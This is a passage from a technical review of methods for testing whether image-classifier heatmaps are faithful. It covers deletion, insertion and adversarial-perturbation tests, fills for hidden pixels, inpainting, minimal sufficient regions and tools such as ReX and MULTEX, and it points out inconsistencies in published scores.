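| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.009 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

With the black fill, the best method is barely distinguishable from random, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. Poolpol and colleagues average the scores over the three classes. If the network gave the same three probabilities for every blackened scan, this average would be exactly 1/3, because the probabilities add up to 1. All the scores with the black fill are close to this, between 0.346 and 0.358. After a few patches were blackened, the network probably gave nearly the same output for every scan, so it hardly mattered which patches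 were blackened next.

With attention masking, the network keeps much more of its confidence when random patches are removed, which leaves room for a good heatmap to do better than random. Poolpol and colleagues call attention masking the most principled way to remove patches and use it for their later experiments. Heatmap methods perform similarly to random when patches are replaced with black, but the best methods do not when the replacement is white. The paper's statement that they perform similarly to random under fixed-intensity replacement is therefore too broad. Filling patches with the scan's lowest intensity, also a single constant for each image, works almost as well as attention masking. The darkest areas of an MRI scan are often air, so that value is common in the images the network was trained on. The results are therefore evidence against values far outside the normal range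 more than against constant fills in general.

The paper concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the test hides patches, but its deletion results suggest a weaker dependence. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM take the first two places with all four techniques, and the differences between them are well within the confidence intervals. How clearly they beat random varies greatly with the technique. The lower places are harder to judge, partly because the paper gives two different scores for GMAR under attention masking, 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another. Grad-CAM does well on this transformer but came last on ViT in the comparison with ReX.

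#### Separating the classes from the method

A heatmap for "malignant" has an advantage in a test that tracks the confidence in "malignant". To measure this advantage, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the five class-specific methods by averaging each method's heatmaps over the three classes. They used absolute gradients so that evidence for and against a class would both count.

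Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random at 0.512. Gradient Attention Rollout's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as Last-layer Attention (0.407) and Attention Rollout (0.413). In the insertion test, where higher is better, Grad-CAM fell from 0.637 to 0.528, below both attention methods. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from information about the class rather than from how they produce explanations.

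That inference is reasonable, but averaging may also damage some heatmaps more than others. HiResCAM's deletion score hardly changed (0.417 to 0.421), and Grad-SAM's improved slightly. Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that their averaging is the best way to make a heatmap class-agnostic. Still, their experiment measures the kind of mismatch that put OSA-DAS's competitors at a disadvantage.

The study covers one task and one type of network, and the classifier's accuracy was only 0.57. Poolpol and colleagues answer that faithfulness concerns what the model does, whether or not it is right. This is correct in principle, but a weak classifier also makes faithfulness harder to measure, because the curves can't fall far if its confidence starts low. They note that results can depend on whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true class, but they don't specify which one they tracked.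 The two would often differ, since 43 per cent of the predictions were wrong.

### Changing every pixel by one unit

Nieradzik and colleagues propose to leave the photograph in view and alter it almost invisibly. Their test uses an adversarial attack, a small change designed to make a classifier fail. If $L$ is the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) and $g_i$ is its gradient with respect to pixel value $i$, the attack changes that value by

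$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(g_i), \qquad \varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{255}.$$

The attack raises or lowers every pixel value by 1 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The test starts from the fully altered image and undoes the changes in the heatmap's order. As with insertion, a larger area under the confidence curve is better. The test leaves out images on which the attack fails.

This test passed the checks that deletion had failed. The random ordering came last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations. Confidence rose or stayed level in 97 per cent of the steps, compared with 67 per cent when pixels were restored to a black image. The rankings also agreed somewhat better across the 15 combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.35 for insertion on black and 0.24 for deletion.

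Nieradzik and colleagues take steady curves as a sign that the images stay close to the training distribution. But confidence can fall even in such images, because a newly restored pixel may be evidence for another class. They also point out that the attack changes the distribution of pixel values about as little as brightening the image by one unit. But the attack usually changes the prediction, while brightening rarely does, so the altered image must be unusual to the network in some way that a count of pixel values doesn't capture.

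A more serious problem is that the test nearly determines its own winner. For small changes, the attack raises the loss by approximately

$$\sum_i g_i \delta_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| ,$$

so undoing the change to pixel value $i$ recovers about $\varepsilon |g_i|$. The fastest recovery comes from undoing the largest values of $|g_i|$ first. But the plain gradient heatmap ranks pixels by the size of the gradient, which is almost the same order. The two best methods were SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, with 0.562, and plain gradients, with 0.544. No other method reached 0.5. When the test instead restored pixels to a black image, plain gradients scored 0.371, worse than the edge detector's 0.401.

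EvalAttAI, the test Nielsen and colleagues propose, has the same weakness. It adds a scaled-down copy of the heatmap to the image and measures how far accuracy falls. The gradient is by definition the direction in which the output changes fastest, so adding a gradient heatmap should lower accuracy the most. Nielsen and colleagues expected plain gradients to be the most faithful method, and plain gradients performed best in their experiments. They also criticise an earlier test for applying an adversarial attack only to selected pixels, because attacks are designed for the whole image. Nieradzik and colleagues' test has the same problem, because its intermediate images have the attack in only some pixels.

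Neither test can produce a sufficient region, because the dog remains visible throughout and the tests only measure how sensitive the network is to tiny changes. Like raw gradients, they can also miss important pixels once the class score has levelled off.

### Painting in realistic content

A generative model can also paint something plausible over the hidden area. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with RadEdit, an image editor for chest X-rays. The study covered six vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, and no ordinary classifiers.

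Each question asks whether the image shows evidence of a particular finding, and radiological datasets supply boxes that mark where the finding is. Xiong and colleagues kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, changed its answer when RadEdit removed the finding from the box, and gave the same answer when RadEdit altered everything outside the box. This left 3,940 samples across six models and two ways of answering. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 2.3 per cent of the questions passed when it answered directly.

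The checks are better than trusting a human-drawn box, since they test whether the box's content affects the classifier's answer. But Xiong and colleagues then score heatmaps by their overlap with the entire box. If a small spot inside the box determines the answer, the box passes all three checks, but a heatmap that marks only that spot gets a low score.

Kelly and colleagues object more generally that using generated edits means explaining one black box with another. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the classifier's dependence on the hidden area, the generator's assumptions about what images look like, or an artefact of the editing. Generators also need a lot of training data, which is often scarce in medicine.

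A generator can also make the sufficient region seem smaller than it is. If it sees only a restored dog's ear, it may well paint a dog around it. The classifier will then recognise the dog mostly from pixels that the generator supplied, and the ear will look like a sufficient region. Xiong and colleagues avoid the corresponding problem in their first edit by instructing RadEdit to remove the finding. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, which also proposes inpainting, discards edits that lead to unrelated classes. This removes obvious failures, but it makes the choice of which edits count as evidence depend partly on the classifier's output.

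Xiong and colleagues' own results give little reason to think that realistic replacements are always better. Their method, MedFocus, hides one anatomical region at a time, such as a lung or the outline of the heart, and selects the region that most reduces the probability of the model's answer when hidden. They tried two ways of hiding the regions and measured how well the selected region overlapped with the verified box, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

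| Area hidden | RadEdit | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Exact outline of the region | 32.7 | 33.8 |
| Box around the region | 32.3 | 37.9 |

Filling with zeros did better in both cases, even though RadEdit had verified the boxes, which could have given it an advantage. This may be because a realistic edit leaves some of the evidence in place, while zeros remove all of it. Hiding the selected region with zeros also reduced the probability of the answer far more than hiding an area of the same size elsewhere, so the effect wasn't just a general reaction to blank areas.

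### Requiring a region to work with many fills

If no single fill is trustworthy, we could require a region to keep the prediction under many fills. Halpern's definition of explanation already allows for this, since it requires the facts to guarantee the outcome in every context in a set $K$. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the definition with three arsonists and a forest. One dropped match burns the forest down in two of the contexts, but the third requires a pair, so only a pair guarantees the fire in all three.

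For images, each context can be a different fill $u$. If $m$ is the mask that shows only the chosen region, the region must satisfy

$$N\big(m \odot x + (1-m) \odot u\big) = N(x) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in } K .$$

Adding fills to $K$ can only rule regions out, so the smallest sufficient region stays the same size or grows. The requirement also solves the problem of the default class. If two of the fills get different classes, the empty region can't satisfy the equation for both.

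Anchors looks for a region that keeps the prediction with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, when other images replace the rest of the photograph. Such a region supports a stronger claim than "these pixels are enough on a black background", but testing it against 100 fills takes 100 runs of the classifier instead of one.

Chockler and colleagues reject this kind of sufficiency for images as unintuitive. That is a weak reason on its own, because intuitiveness is a matter of plausibility, and an unintuitive region may correctly show that the classifier needs more than people expect.

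A better reason is that the requirement makes the region's size depend on how strongly the classifier responds to things that were never in the original photograph. Suppose a dog's muzzle is enough for the label "dog" on a plain background. If the fill is a photograph of a cat, the combined image shows a muzzle and most of a cat, and "cat" may be a reasonable output. The muzzle then fails the test, and the region has to grow until the classifier outputs "dog" despite the cat. If $K$ contained every possible image, including ones designed to fool the network, the region would probably have to cover nearly the whole photograph.

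## Whether a smaller region is a better explanation

Even if everyone agreed on a fill, it would take an argument to get from the size of a region to the quality of a heatmap. Valois and colleagues give it briefly: if a heatmap is correct, the region extracted from it must have the minimal number of pixels, so this number measures how close the heatmap is to the cause of the output. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

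1. A good heatmap ranks the pixels that cause the prediction first.
2. Restoring pixels in that order recovers the prediction with as few pixels as possible.
3. Therefore, the fewer pixels a heatmap needs, the better it is.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If both premises are true, good heatmaps lead to small regions, but bad heatmaps might too. The premises imply only that a heatmap that needs more than the minimum region is not a good one, and nobody knows the minimum for a real photograph.

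A small region is good evidence for a weaker conclusion, that the heatmap has located *a* sufficient region. Suppose that 100 particular pixels of a 224-by-224 photograph are enough for the label and that nothing works without all of them. A random ordering would have to restore about 99 per cent of the photograph, on average, to include all 100. A heatmap that recovers the label after 500 pixels must therefore contain information about the network.

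Chockler and colleagues defend size as a criterion because it indicates how much extraneous information an explanation contains. This is convincing when one region lies inside another, since the larger one includes pixels that the classifier does not need. It is less convincing for regions in different places. In the four-pixel classifier, which outputs "dog" if $p_3$ is visible or if both $p_1$ and $p_2$ are, $\{p_1, p_2\}$ is twice the size of $\{p_3\}$, but neither contains anything extraneous.

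### Correct heatmaps that need extra pixels

The second premise fails for the same classifier if causes are defined by responsibility. Computed on the full photograph, responsibility is 1/2 for $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and 0 for $p_4$. A heatmap with exactly these values is correct by that definition, but its first three pixels are tied, so the restoring procedure has to order them arbitrarily. It needs one pixel if $p_3$ comes first and two otherwise, so it averages 1⅔ pixels over random orders, while the minimum is 1.

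Responsibility measured from the blank image puts $p_3$ first, which avoids the problem in this example but not in general. Suppose a classifier outputs "dog" if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both visible or if $p_3$ and $p_4$ are. All four pixels then have responsibility 1/2 under either definition, so the correct heatmap ranks them equally. If tied pixels are revealed in random order, the second pixel completes a pair with probability 1/3, and otherwise the third always does. The correct heatmap needs 2⅔ pixels on average. A heatmap that ranks $p_1$ and $p_2$ first and gives the other two a score of zero needs only 2, so it is rated better even though it is wrong about half of the pixels that matter.

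### How many regions a photograph has

This matters because many photographs have more than one sufficient region. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) recounts an early hint of this from the development of a heatmap method. In some photographs, a small region was enough for the network to predict the class, but removing that region did not lower the network's confidence. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searched for sufficient regions systematically with a tool called SAG, which divides each photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches. It found an average of two regions per photograph when they could not overlap, and five when they could share one patch.

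Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, search without a grid. Their tool, MULTEX, starts from a ReX heatmap, places a circular window, or "searchlight", at a random position, and runs the classifier with only the pixels inside the window visible. If the classifier doesn't give the original label, MULTEX enlarges the window a few times, then moves it towards an area of higher average responsibility and tries again. Once the classifier gives the label, MULTEX blanks the window and restores its pixels in order of responsibility until the label reappears, which removes many unnecessary pixels. After many searches, it looks for the largest collection of regions whose overlap stays within a chosen limit, which was zero in the experiments.

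Chockler, Kelly and Kroening ran both tools on about 3,900 ImageNet photographs. Their counts give the following shares of photographs with more than one region.

| Network | MULTEX, same top class | MULTEX, at least 90% of original confidence | SAG, at least 90% of original confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92% | 48% | 30% |
| ViT | 31% | 5% | 10% |
| ConvNeXt | 98% | 13% | 28% |

Under the top-class rule, the two convolutional networks normally have several sufficient regions per photograph. ResNet50 had about 3.4. ViT's figure is lower partly because ReX's regions for that network average 17 per cent of the image, and no more than five of that size fit without overlapping.

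The other columns show that the share depends heavily on the rule. On ConvNeXt, it falls from 98 to 13 per cent when a region must also keep most of the original confidence. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening observe that this network needs few pixels to assign a class but many to assign it with high confidence. They also claim that MULTEX finds more regions than SAG, but at the 90 per cent level this is true only for ResNet50. SAG blurs the hidden area whereas MULTEX replaces it with a constant, so the two tools may be measuring how the classifiers respond to different fills.

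In theory the number of explanations can be enormous. No explanation contains another, so by Sperner's theorem an image with $n$ pixels has at most $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ of them. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening show that a classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green can reach this limit. In an entirely green image, any half of the pixels is an explanation, and every heatmap, including a random one, gets the same perfect score.

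### What the first region leaves out

In a photograph that ResNet50 labels "tennis racket", MULTEX found three sufficient regions. Two include part of the racket and have a confidence of about 0.23. The third is a piece of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. A developer would want to know about the shorts, but a restoring procedure can miss them because it stops at whichever region the heatmap ranks first. A heatmap that marks the racket and one that marks the shorts could get identical scores even if they share no highly ranked pixels.

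A simple extension would recover some of this information. After the first region is complete, the procedure could hide it permanently, return to the blank image and continue down the ranking until the label returns again. For the four-pixel classifier, the orders $p_3, p_1, p_2, p_4$ and $p_3, p_4, p_1, p_2$ both need one pixel in the ordinary test. In the second round, the first order needs two pixels and the other needs three, because it restores the useless $p_4$ first. Lists of sizes are harder to rank than single numbers, but they would distinguish these two heatmaps.

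People may also benefit from seeing more than the smallest region. *One Explanation is Not Enough* reports a study in which 100 participants tried to predict how a classifier's output would change. Those who saw several regions arranged in a graph were significantly more accurate than those who saw ordinary heatmaps, although the graphs took longer to read.

### Region size as a trait of the network

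Valois and colleagues claim that the minimal-size score is independent of the model's accuracy, which is true at least in a narrow sense. The procedure compares the network's output with its earlier output and never uses the correct label, so a wrong prediction can have a small region as easily as a right one.

But region sizes differ greatly between networks, even when the same tool finds the regions. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake ran ReX with identical settings on 15 networks, three from each of five families. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 500 of which had known labels. One of the families, EVA, consists of vision transformers pre-trained in a way that suits very large networks.

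| Family | Average region, share of image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 23–25% | 80–84% |
| ResNet152 | 13–14% | 83–84% |
| ViT | 10–16% | 87–90% |
| EVA | 5–7% | 89% |
| ConvNeXt | 5–8% | 88–89% |

The more accurate networks mostly have smaller regions, with a correlation of about −0.85 between accuracy and region size in the reported averages for the 15 networks. This doesn't show that higher accuracy causes smaller regions, because the network families also differ in age, training data and image resolution. Because region size varies by network, a score of 0.1 would be poor for a heatmap of a ConvNeXt but excellent for one of an Inception network. Scores also depend on the network in the results from Valois and colleagues, where the gap between plain occlusion's scores on Swin-V2 and ViT-B is about nine times the gap between the average scores of occlusion and OSA-DAS.

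Kelly, Chanchal and Blake conclude that larger networks tend to have smaller regions. But one version of ViT Huge averages 15.6 per cent, while the smaller ViT Large averages 9.9 per cent. Another version of ViT Huge averages 10.3 per cent, so a network's training and set-up seem to matter as well as its design.

The regions also lie in different places. The study measures overlap with the Dice coefficient, $2|A \cap B| / (|A| + |B|)$, which is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions with no pixel in common. For the best network of each family, the average overlap between two networks ranged from 0.14 (EVA and Inception) to 0.30 (ConvNeXt and ViT). Part of the low overlap is due to differences in region size. If EVA's region covers 5.2 per cent of the image and Inception's covers 22.4 per cent, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.38, even if EVA's region lies entirely inside Inception's. A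 low overlap also does not show that the networks rely on different things, because several regions may each be enough for a network's prediction, and ReX returns only the one it ranks highest. Giving one network's region to another network would be a more direct test.

#### Regions for wrong predictions

Misclassified photographs had larger regions. After allowing for differences in accuracy between networks, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake estimate the increase at 2.6 per cent of the image. A smaller check with 50 photographs from another collection, Caltech-256, gave 3.3 per cent, but judging from the reported accuracies, the 15 networks made only about 37 wrong predictions in total.

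The study suggests checking region size after classification to see whether a prediction resembles earlier correct or incorrect ones. This seems optimistic for individual photographs. EVA Giant's regions average 5.2 per cent of the image for correct predictions and 6.5 per cent for incorrect ones. ReX's region sizes varied much more than this between photographs in the earlier comparison of tools, so a difference this small would be hard to detect in a single photograph. An older study found the opposite effect.

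### Regions that mean nothing to people

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for small sufficient regions to expose faults in classifiers. They define overinterpretation as a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to people. Their search starts with the full image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least, so the pixels that remain longest are those that best support the prediction. For larger photographs, it uses gradients to choose many pixels to mask at a time.

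The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. Carter and colleagues kept the best-ranked 5 per cent of each image, or about 51 pixels out of 1,024, and replaced the rest with zeros. Four people tried to classify 100 such images. The table compares their accuracy with that of one network, ResNet20.

| Pixels shown | ResNet20 trained on full images | ResNet20 trained on such subsets | People |
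|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.5% | n/a | about 94% |
| Best-ranked 5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 19.2% |
| Random 5% | 10.0% | 50.3% | not tested |

The network lost no accuracy on images that people could hardly recognise, and its confidence was slightly higher than on the full images. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1 per cent of the photograph to reach 90 per cent confidence, and the selected pixels were often near the border. They were mainly on the plate and the table for a pizza, and in the sky for a traffic light.

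These regions would score very well on a test that counts pixels. Carter and colleagues regard them as symptoms of a defect in the network and treat larger regions as an improvement. Both judgments can be right, because a small region can show that the heatmap works well and also that the network is defective. Chockler and colleagues likewise accept that a good explanation should reveal the information a model uses, even when people find that information unintuitive.

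The size found for Inception v3 also suggests that ReX's regions can be far from the smallest possible. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake report 23.9 per cent for the same type of network, although their stopping rule requires only the top class. Carter and colleagues required 90 per cent confidence and still found regions less than half as large. Part of the gap may arise because they used confidently classified photographs, which may be easier, or because the network's weights differed.

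### A fault in the network or an artefact of masking

Carter and colleagues' results have two possible interpretations. The networks may have learned patterns that predict the class in these collections but will cause errors elsewhere. Or an image that is 95 per cent blank may be so unlike a photograph that the network's output has little to do with how it classifies actual photographs.

Random subsets count against a crude version of the second reading. ResNet20 classified them no better than chance, although they were just as blank as the selected ones, so the particular pixels must matter. But the search examines a huge number of partly masked images and keeps those with the highest confidence, so it might find images that happen to fool one network. When Carter and colleagues gave subsets chosen with one ResNet18 to a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start,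 accuracy fell from 94.8 to 25.8 per cent. One would expect such a drop if many of the patterns were peculiar to the first network.

Carter and colleagues conclude that the patterns are real statistical signals in the image collections, because a new network can learn from the subsets. A ResNet20 trained only on the selected pixels reached 92.5 per cent accuracy on the corresponding test subsets, and this also worked when one type of network chose the pixels and another learned from them. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on 10 per cent of each photograph reached 71.4 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for the original network.

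That conclusion may be too strong, because the search also used the original network to choose pixels in the test images that supported that network's prediction. The arrangement of the pixels could therefore reveal the prediction, much as a bird-shaped blank reveals a bird. A new network might learn to predict the class from the arrangement without learning anything about the objects, which could explain why its accuracy came close to the original network's. A control experiment could settle this by having the search choose pixels to support a randomly assigned class. If a new network could learn those random classes from the training subsets and predict them on the test subsets, the choice of pixels would be revealing the class.

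Input dropout gives mixed evidence. Carter and colleagues trained networks on images with a random 20 per cent of the pixels set to zero, so that missing pixels were no longer unfamiliar input. These networks had larger sufficient regions, as the masking explanation predicts. They were also more accurate on images with noise, blur and other corruptions (75.5 per cent compared with 69.4 for ResNet20), which suggests that the training also made them rely less on some unreliable patterns. Combining several networks into one classifier enlarged the regions too, presumably because the region must contain evidence for each network.

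Carter and colleagues found that wrong predictions had smaller regions than correct ones at every confidence level they tried. They take this as a sign that overinterpretation causes real errors. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake found larger regions for wrong predictions, so the direction of the effect may depend on the images, the search or the stopping rule. Neither result supports a general rule that a prediction with a small region is more likely to be wrong, or more likely to be right.

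Kelly, Chanchal and Blake suggest that the very small regions of EVA and ConvNeXt may indicate overfitting, and that the large regions of Inception may mean it handles masked images poorly. Overfitting in the usual sense seems unlikely, because EVA and ConvNeXt were among the most accurate networks on photographs outside their training set. Overinterpretation would be compatible with that accuracy, since the same misleading patterns can occur in the training and test photographs.

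Unmasked photographs could help decide particular cases. If ResNet50 uses tennis shorts as evidence of a racket, it should give the racket label unusually often to photographs of people who wear such shorts and hold nothing. If it doesn't, the label it gives the isolated piece of cloth is probably weak evidence of how it classifies whole photographs.

### Scattered pixels and connected regions

A region's size is also independent of its shape. Five per cent of a photograph could be a dog's face or 2,500 separate specks, and the minimal-size score would be the same. Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, propose a measure of the arrangement alone. They keep the 20 per cent of pixels with the largest absolute heatmap scores, so that the number of pixels $|V|$ is the same for every heatmap. They then compute

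$$\text{MST-C} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{A}} \cdot \frac{|V|}{L},$$

and multiply the result by a constant for readability. $A$ is the area of the convex hull, the shape that a rubber band would make around all the selected pixels. $L$ is the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines that connects every selected pixel. Higher scores mean more compact heatmaps.

A solid block of 100 by 100 pixels in a 224-by-224 image would score about 320 on the scale of the published results. Grad-CAM averaged 265 on a ResNet and 198 on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Integrated gradients averaged between 116 and 119 on the three networks in the study.

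Mesgari and colleagues intend compactness to measure how easily people can read a heatmap, though they have not yet tested it with people. They do not present it as a sign of correctness. Over 250 photographs, it had no consistent correlation with faithfulness, as measured by ROAD, or with agreement with human outlines. They also acknowledge that it favours blobs. When they made one method's heatmaps progressively coarser, the score peaked well past the point where they thought the heatmaps looked best.

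Compactness, like size, has difficulty with multiple regions. Splitting the solid block into two blocks of 71 by 71 pixels in opposite corners means the rubber band has to enclose most of the space between them, and the score drops from about 320 to 190. A heatmap that correctly marks two dogs at opposite ends of a photograph would therefore count as much less legible than one that marks a single large dog.

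A better reason than legibility to prefer connected regions is that restricting the shape gives a search fewer chances to find an arrangement that fools the network by accident. A 224-by-224 photograph contains about 635 million rectangles, but the number of ways to choose 5 per cent of its pixels has more than 4,000 digits. Fong and Vedaldi penalised abrupt changes in their masks for a similar reason. However, the smallest connected region may be much larger than the smallest region of any shape.

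Preferring the smallest region can also exclude the explanation that people would choose. For a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a man, MULTEX found one region in separate pieces and another that was a thin strip of the bus. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening note that the strip is smaller but that a person might prefer the region in pieces.

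## Checking region size against other tests

Researchers usually report several scores for a heatmap, and the scores often disagree. Chockler and colleagues give the example of ReX's heatmap for a photograph of starfish, which has a good insertion score of 0.97 but a deletion score of 0.32, which looks bad. Both scores measure confidence relative to the full photograph. For a photograph of a bison, where the heatmap has one peak, the deletion score is only 0.10. The starfish heatmap has four separate peaks, and ReX can extract a different sufficient region from each.

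### The case against deletion scores

Chockler and colleagues argue that the starfish score is high because masking four peaks takes a long time. In their view, the usual preference for low deletion scores assumes that the photograph has only one explanation, or that the tool finds only one. A heatmap could get a low score on a photograph with several explanations only if it were uninformative outside the first explanation, because masking would then continue almost at random and break up the evidence for the others. They conclude that a low deletion score reflects the model and the type of image, not the quality of the explanation.

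Suppose that each of four starfish covers 4 per cent of a photograph, and that any quarter of one starfish is enough for full confidence, while anything less gives none. The smallest sufficient region is then 1 per cent of the photograph. To remove the label, a mask must hide more than three quarters of every starfish, or just over 12 per cent of the photograph, so no heatmap can get a deletion score below 0.12, however well it ranks the pixels. With only one starfish, the limit would be 0.03.

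But region size has a lower limit too, and neither limit varies between heatmaps of the same prediction. All the tools in the ReX comparison ran on the same photographs, so extra starfish make a low deletion score harder for all of them to achieve. With ResNet50 and the ImageNet photographs, the average deletion score was 0.098 for GradientShap and 0.340 for ReX. The number of explanations can't account for that difference unless the other half of the argument, about nearly random masking, is also right.

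A more basic reply is that deletion tests a different causal claim. It measures how much of the image must be hidden to destroy the prediction. The starfish photograph's high score is correct because the label doesn't depend on any single starfish. An insertion curve can't show whether covering the highlighted pixels would change the prediction, so anyone who wants to know that needs the deletion score. A low deletion score is irrelevant to a heatmap's quality only if a good heatmap is one that locates a sufficient region.

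Two photographs are also weak evidence that several explanations cause high deletion scores. The search for multiple regions with MULTEX found more than one sufficient region in most photographs for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but in fewer than a third for ViT. ReX's deletion scores on ImageNet are higher for ResNet50 (0.340) and ConvNeXt (0.349) than for ViT (0.201), which adds a little support. Comparing the number of regions with the deletion score for each photograph would be a much better test.

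### Three rankings of the same tools

The averages show the same conflict as the starfish example. On ImageNet with ResNet50, NoiseTunnel needs much larger regions than ReX (0.185 against 0.033) but has a much better deletion score (0.127 against 0.340). The rank correlations below come from ranking all the tools from best to worst on each score, using their published ImageNet averages. A value of 1 means two scores put the tools in the same order, and −1 means the orders are reversed.

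| Network | Region size and insertion | Region size and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (nine tools) | 0.98 | −0.58 |
| ViT (eight tools) | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| ConvNeXt (eight tools) | 1.00 | −0.38 |

Region size agrees almost perfectly with insertion, but this adds little support for region size because the two tests measure nearly the same thing. Both restore pixels to a masked image in the same order. Region size records when the class returns, and insertion averages the confidence along the way. ReX has the best insertion score in 7 of the 12 combinations of network and image collection, and LIME in the other five. GradientShap has the best deletion score in 11 of the 12.

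The comparison left out a random ordering, but KernelShap's published scores can substitute for one because its heatmaps probably rank pixels almost at random. Masking a random 30 per cent of the pixels and restoring a random 70 per cent both leave a random 70 per cent visible, so the areas under the insertion and deletion curves should be equal on average for a random ordering. KernelShap's two scores differ by no more than 0.01 in each of the 12 combinations, and for ViT on the VOC photographs both are 0.2579.

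With ResNet50 on ImageNet, KernelShap has a better (lower) deletion score, 0.265, than the four tools with the smallest regions: LIME (0.331), ReX (0.340), RISE (0.373) and Grad-CAM (0.407). The random ordering in Nieradzik and colleagues' deletion test did similarly well. If an almost random ranking beats four informative ones, the score must reflect something other than importance, probably the damage that scattered blank pixels do to a network. This is a stronger reason to distrust deletion scores than the starfish example, but it doesn't apply to ViT, where ReX, LIME and RISE all have much better deletion scores than KernelShap.

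The other study of region size shows a similar conflict. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2024) give the figures for individual networks in *Supplementary Material for Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation*. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients has the best deletion score of the four methods, 0.086, but needs 52 per cent of the photograph to recover the feature vector. OSA-DAS, their own method, has the worst deletion score, 0.291, but the smallest region, 14 per cent. These deletion scores are based on raw confidence, so they are not comparable with those for ReX.

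### Dividing by the region size

Valois and colleagues combine the three measurements into one "overall" score. If $I$ is the area under the insertion curve, $D$ the area under the deletion curve and $s_{\min}$ the minimal-size score, the formula is

$$\text{overall} = \frac{I - D}{s_{\min}} ,$$

and higher is better. The numerator is a sensible quantity. Masking the top-ranked pixels leaves the bottom-ranked ones visible, so with the same fill, $D$ is the insertion score that the heatmap would get if its ranking were reversed. $I - D$ therefore measures how much better the ranking is than its reverse, and it is zero on average for a random ranking.

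Dividing by region size causes trouble when $I - D$ is negative, because a larger region then improves the overall score. This happens with Guided Grad-CAM, which has an average insertion score of 0.289, a deletion score of 0.298 and a region of 0.515, for an overall score of about −0.017. If the region were the whole photograph, the score would rise to −0.009, and if it were only 5 per cent, the score would fall to −0.18.

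The formula also causes problems when the numerator is positive. With 32 steps, the smallest possible region is 1/32 of the photograph, and a heatmap that needs one step scores twice as high overall as one that needs two, if their curves have the same areas. When the network's original confidence is low, the numerator shrinks, but the region size may not. If region size and insertion follow each other as closely as they do in the ReX comparison, the formula in effect counts restoring twice and masking once, rather than balancing the three areas evenly as Valois and colleagues say. Reporting the three numbers separately would avoid these problems.

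#### Averages that do not match

The main paper gives averages over three networks. For integrated gradients, two of them don't follow from the figures in the supplement.

| Integrated gradients | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.086 | 0.248 |
| ViT-B | 0.223 | 0.378 |
| Swin-V2 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
| Mean of these three | 0.162 | 0.340 |
| Average in the main paper | 0.234 | 0.267 |

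The published conference version and the preprint have the same discrepancy. Swapping the two Swin-V2 figures gives means of 0.234 and 0.268, almost exactly the averages in the main paper, so someone probably swapped them in one of the two places. The supplement's version looks more plausible, because integrated gradients has a higher insertion than deletion score on the other two networks. But Guided Grad-CAM has a higher deletion than insertion score on Swin-V2, so this isn't decisive. The other methods' averages agree with the supplement to within 0.002.

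The overall scores contain a separate error. The paper gives 0.123 for integrated gradients and −0.034 for Guided Grad-CAM, but applying the formula to the paper's own averages gives 0.064 and −0.017. Using the supplement's figures would raise the integrated gradients score to about 0.34.

None of these corrections changes the order of the methods. OSA-DAS still leads plain occlusion, 0.901 to 0.880. But that lead depends on ResNet-50, where the formula gives 1.74 for OSA-DAS and 0.70 for occlusion. Occlusion is ahead on ViT-B (0.66 to 0.57) and Swin-V2 (1.68 to 0.91).

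### Studies of agreement between scores

Tomsett and colleagues (2020) compared tests of faithfulness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. The results depended heavily on details such as whether hidden pixels were replaced with zeros or noise, and whether masking began with the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring pixels. They suggested that tests meant to measure faithfulness may be measuring different properties.

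In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) extended this work to more tests, including region size. Their "minimal subset" scores count how many pixels must be restored before the original class returns, and how many must be masked before it is lost. They tested 14 heatmap methods on eight image collections, using 256 correctly classified images from each and a random heatmap as a control. Most pairs of scores had low correlations.

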